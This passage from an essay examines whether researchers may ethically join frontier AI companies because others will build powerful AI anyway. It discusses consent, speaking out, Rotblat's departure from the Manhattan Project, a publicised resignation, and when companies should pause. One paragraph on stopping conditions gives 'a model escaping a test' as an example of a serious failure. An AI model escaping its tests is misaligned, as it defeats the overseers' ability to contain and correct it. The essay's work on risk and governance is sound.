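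An objection defeats the weak form of the argument only if it shows that taking part is forbidden. Williams's defense of integrity doesn't show this for people who believe in the work. Gardner's account of complicity does show it for people who join for money or excitement and think of the careless rival only as an excuse, though the doubts about his condition apply here too. The debt that remains after choosing a lesser evil isn't a reason to stay out.

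Lack of consent is an objection to the weak form in one important kind of case, where taking part raises the risk of extinction but still has the higher expected value because it brings enough benefits to compensate. In one example in the previous section, a company's entry raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but had an expected net gain of seven million lives because AI would end all death. That company would be risking everyone's life without their consent, and it couldn't say that it was protecting them from extinction, as a company that lowered the risk could.

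Some people who believe in moral constraints would make an exception when the stakes are high enough. For example, they might allow a company to impose a small risk without permission if the benefits were enormous. But AI companies nearly always describe the stakes as enormous, so almost any AI company that trusted its own forecasts would qualify for the exception.

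## What does the argument demand of those who accept it?

A researcher who joins an AI company because refusing would make things worse relies on facts that can change, such as how close the company's rivals are and how much its caution achieves. She can help change some of these facts, and the argument gives her reasons to try.

Someone who helps build powerful AI only because others will build it anyway should prefer a world in which nobody builds it. Similarly, a man who buys a gun because all his neighbors have one should welcome an offer from them to all give up their guns together. If he refuses, fear of his neighbors wasn't his only reason for buying it.

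The participant's test also supports working for an international agreement. The hypothetical company in that test reduced extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points by being careful, which saves 40 million lives in expectation. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. A company that made the agreement ten percentage points more likely would save another 40 million lives in expectation. If saving that many lives justifies spending billions on building AI, it also justifies spending heavily on getting the agreement.

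Someone who accepts the argument also has to be honest about the danger. The public can't accept a risk, or authorize anyone to judge it, if the people who know most about it play it down. Governments won't limit a technology they think is harmless. Under Pinkert's requirement, she should also be willing to stop if enough of the others would, and should tell them so. If one of her premises turns out to be false, she has to find another justification or leave.

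The premises a person accepts determine what she should ask governments for. Carlsmith thinks the benefits don't yet justify the risk, so he is consistent in wanting a global halt. Amodei believes in the benefits, so he needn't want a halt, but he also values an extra year or two of safety work, which commits him to seeking that time.

### A greater responsibility

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, admits that he isn't sure what someone should do if she can't stop the race to build it but thinks she can build it more safely than her competitors. He is sure, however, that anyone who takes on that job has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in her power to change the circumstances.

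"Everything" is too strong if he means it literally. A company that spent all its money on campaigning would have no frontier models and lose the position that it says gives it influence. A more defensible standard is that a company should keep moving money, staff and attention into changing the circumstances as long as this reduces the danger more than extra care in building would.

Soares thinks Anthropic falls short even by its leaders' own beliefs. In a television interview in September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to an answer was that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". Few viewers would have guessed that he has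 put the chance of doom at 10% to 25%. Amodei has written about the danger at length, but many people who saw the interview will never read his essays.

Amodei's record on changing the circumstances is better. In November he outlined a law that would make companies assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. But he also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what the leading companies ask for, so his prediction that it can't happen makes it a little less likely.

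Anthropic's leaked draft bill asked for less than Amodei did. Cimino said that some ideas, including those in Amodei's first essay on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to write them into policy. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody puts an ideal law into a draft for Congress, but thinks it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a weak draft as a starting point as late as September. If a company says it builds dangerous technology only because others will, its lobbyists should ask for the strongest limits on everyone that they can realistically get.

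### Speaking from inside

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argue that people who joined AI companies to make AI safer should say so publicly if they consider the present race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. An employee who wants to keep her political capital needn't call the race insane. She could say that she would cooperate with a ban if enough others did, and will otherwise try to win. Bagiński and Buteau add that influential employees should press their companies to let staff speak without retaliation, and should say publicly if that effort fails.

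Bagiński and Buteau give three reasons. Silence keeps everyone from learning how many insiders would support a ban. Working inside a company also changes people, whether or not they speak. And if people who join for good reasons normally stay silent, their silence gives cover to those who join for money or status. They therefore want worried people outside the companies to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who don't.

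Employees of several AI companies objected. One safety researcher thought a ban had no political chance, so a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy the managers the researcher hoped to influence. Senior executives might stop listening to safety staff on other questions if they came to see them as radical troublemakers. The researcher preferred to make the case in internal memos.

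Others rejected a ban on the merits. One opposed it because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and because companies would stockpile computing power to use once the ban ended. Another thought a pause would achieve more later, when there would be better evidence of misalignment and AI systems could help with alignment research, and worried that calling for one too early would use up political support. Bagiński and Buteau aren't asking these people to speak against their beliefs. But outsiders can't tell whether a silent employee disagrees with a ban or is protecting her influence or salary, so Bagiński and Buteau's rule of suspicion would apply in all three cases.

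People also stay silent for reasons other than fear of an employer. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a statement that its supporters circulated mostly among alignment researchers outside the leading companies. Some declined to sign even though they agreed with it.

A capabilities researcher at Anthropic went further than most of the objectors. The researcher thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and reported saying such things inside the company with few social consequences. The researcher also said they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way. This statement is close to what Pinkert asks of his weapons dealers. Someone at a rival company who reads it learns that others might match her restraint, which she could not have learned from a memo internal to Anthropic.

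The worry about credibility is still reasonable, because a safety researcher whom nobody consults can't make a model safer. That worry can excuse her from campaigning, but not from correcting a false impression. If she talks cheerfully about alignment on a podcast and never mentions that she would rather everyone stopped, listeners may conclude that the experts have the problem under control. She could prevent this by stating her view in one sentence. If her company forbade her to say it, that would be evidence that she can't influence the company from inside.

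Speaking frankly is probably riskier at some companies than at others. Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction while leading alignment science at Anthropic. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which may make their former colleagues more cautious, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the atomic bomb, is the best-known example of someone who joined a dangerous project because a rival might finish first and left when that reason no longer applied. *Leaving the Manhattan Project* (2005) quotes him explaining that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to stop Germany from using one, and that he never envisaged dropping it on anyone, even the Germans.

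He reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, at the beginning of 1944. In an interview in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he says he realized almost at once that his fear was groundless. Even with enormous resources and no fighting on their own soil, the Americans were still a long way from a bomb, and Germany was already losing the war. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he stayed, unhappily, for most of the year.

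Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. According to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat decided to leave because of this news, which he heard from James Chadwick, the British physicist he had followed to America. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why, so he agreed to say that he wanted to be nearer his family in Europe. *Rotblat* (2009) adds that the officials had a thick file accusing him of spying.

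In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Joseph Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat wondered why the others stayed, and Underwood gives three explanations. Some were curious whether the theory would prove right. Others thought a bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. And some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared that saying so or leaving would hurt their careers.

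Curiosity and careers had kept people at work without giving them a moral reason to continue. Saving lives in the war with Japan was a moral reason, but Rotblat had wanted a bomb to prevent anyone from using one. Ending the war with a bomb meant using it, against a country that wasn't about to build its own. A scientist could defend that aim, but he needed to make a new case for the work, because the danger of a German bomb no longer justified it. An AI company also needs to make a new case if it enters the field to counter a careless American rival, sees that rival improve, and then says it has to keep going because of China.

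Some of the scientists who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. Saunders describes a petition, started by the physicist Leo Szilard, that asked President Truman not to drop the bomb until Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had a chance to respond. The petition never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. The project could not have built the bomb without its scientists, but they had little say over it once it was finished.

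The setting may also have made it harder to stop and think. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* notes that many of the scientists were young, that the laboratory met their material needs, and that they called the bomb "the gadget". The essay suggests treating such features as a signal to re-examine the work and talk to mentors, rather than avoiding every workplace that has them, which would be impractical.

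Rotblat's case is only one episode, and wartime secrecy made his choice harder than an AI researcher's. But he faced a single rival, and an intelligence mission could confirm that it had failed. Even so, he stayed on the project for months after he began to doubt, and almost no one else left. An AI researcher who waits for equally clear proof that the race is unnecessary will probably never get it, because there are several rivals and some of them will always seem close.

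Saunders therefore advises people in a race to keep checking where their rivals are. He warns against "racing your own shadow", or hurrying because of an unverified threat. A competitor that is close behind only because it copies the leader, for example through distillation, may not be able to overtake.

Checking rivals' intentions is harder, especially for someone whose justification for their work depends on those intentions being bad. After leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh found that he had underestimated his own motivated reasoning. He spent three months talking to people outside the company, including employees of other AI companies. The more he saw that competitors shared Anthropic's worries, the harder he found it to dismiss the possibility that his work had made the world worse. Employees could have some of these conversations while they still work at an AI company.

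### A resignation with an audience

Jacob Coxon left in nearly the opposite way to Rotblat, publicly announcing his departure after three years of research on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff raced because they thought no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

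He also asked researchers still at the companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". His question implies that AI may be coming anyway, but that this doesn't settle what a researcher should do about it.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed much of what he said. Hubinger added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

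Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thought it more likely to cause anxiety than change. Coxon had suggested no legislation, identified no project that a government could shut down, named no leader who should resign and published no emails or examples of negligence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting".

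The criticism is partly fair, because a regulator can't act on a general warning. But people can truthfully report a danger without knowing how to remove it, just as an engineer can warn that a bridge is unsafe without having a design for a new one. Documents would have made his charge of irresponsibility easier to test, though publishing them might have broken his duty of confidentiality. Hubinger and Marks supplied some of the missing support on the size of the risk.

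His resignation probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, since the company can hire someone else. It had an effect because he explained it, whereas security officials had forbidden Rotblat to explain his. Few resignations attract this much attention, and later ones will attract less. A worried researcher who wants her resignation to have an effect would do well to include the details Forlini found missing, such as a specific decision she objected to and what she thinks the company or the government should do instead.

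Saunders, who left OpenAI before Coxon did, describes warning signs that should prompt a resignation. They include managers who keep information or power from an employee, bad decisions that nobody corrects, and alternatives to racing that nobody takes seriously. He thinks the safest default in such cases is to leave. At OpenAI, he and several others argued for a commitment not to release models with a high or critical risk unless the company could reduce that risk. The company agreed, which is evidence that insiders can have influence. But the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders writes that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left, which weakens a promise that depends on insiders to defend it.

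### "We would stop"

Companies need stopping conditions too. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

Two facts that might have triggered the promise haven't done so. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that Amodei acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. These facts show that nobody yet knows how to build the most capable systems safely, not that doing so is impossible. Proof of impossibility is unlikely ever to emerge, so on a literal reading the promise may never take effect.

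A gradual loss of confidence is more realistic, but it depends heavily on how the company interprets bad news. Suppose its leaders are 90% sure that safe AI is possible, and that a serious failure, such as a model escaping a test, is twice as likely if they are wrong. After four independent failures, their confidence should fall to 36%. If they usually find a reassuring explanation and treat each failure as only 1.2 times as likely if they are wrong, their confidence will take thirteen failures to fall below 50%. These figures are invented, but two honest people with the same evidence could differ by that much. Waiting until 50% would be reckless, since the leaders would keep building despite seeing a 49% chance that nobody could do it safely.

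Anthropic's original promise to pause was easier to check than the present one, which depends on what Amodei believes. Under the original, outsiders could at least try to judge whether the company's safety measures were keeping up with its models. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced the old commitment with roadmaps, which are goals it publishes and grades itself against.

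Embedded evaluators could report that the company had ignored a warning, which would make an unreasonable belief harder to maintain, but they couldn't halt training. Amodei's proposed law would give outside checks legal force. Until Congress passes something like it, whether Anthropic stops is up to the people who would lose most if it did. Saunders thinks that even people who have worked hard to make a system safe can't be trusted to judge its dangers, and wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in such decisions.

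He also wants a large margin for error. Benefits of 1.1 times the harms aren't enough for him, though ten times might be. The hypothetical company in the participant's test fails this standard even in its more favorable case. Its care and the earlier cures removed the equivalent of 0.53 percentage points of risk, while its speed added 0.3, a ratio of less than two. Demanding ten to one would sometimes forbid work that would save lives. But the estimates are rough, the estimators are biased and nobody can reverse an extinction, so a company should want the benefits to far exceed the harms on its own figures.

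A company can stop without shutting down. Saunders suggests that it could stop making its models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable. It could still earn money, pay its safety researchers and resume if the evidence improved. A promise to stop is therefore easier to keep, and companies have less excuse for refusing to specify one.

### When each premise would lapse

A company or researcher could adopt the following conditions in advance and ask someone independent to watch for them.

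1. **Someone will build powerful AI anyway.** This lapses if a law or treaty binds every leading developer and inspectors can verify that they comply. It weakens for a leading company if its rivals fall far behind once they can no longer copy its models.
2. **A careful builder improves the outcome.** This lapses for a company if outside evaluators find its precautions no better than its rivals'. It also lapses if rivals' records show that its releases made them hurry, and the added risk outweighs any precautions they copied.
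3. **The benefits are large and delay is costly.** The claim about delay lapses if specialized AI produces most new treatments without more powerful general systems, or if drug companies already have more promising treatments than they can test.
4. **Taking part has the higher expected value.** This lapses if an independent group with access to the company's data estimates that its speed does more harm than its care and the earlier benefits do good.
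5. **No moral constraint forbids taking part.** For anyone who thinks large risks need consent, this lapses if the best estimate shows that the company raises the total risk of extinction and the public hasn't agreed to it. For a researcher, it is in doubt if she finds that she would stay even if her work did nothing to reduce the danger.
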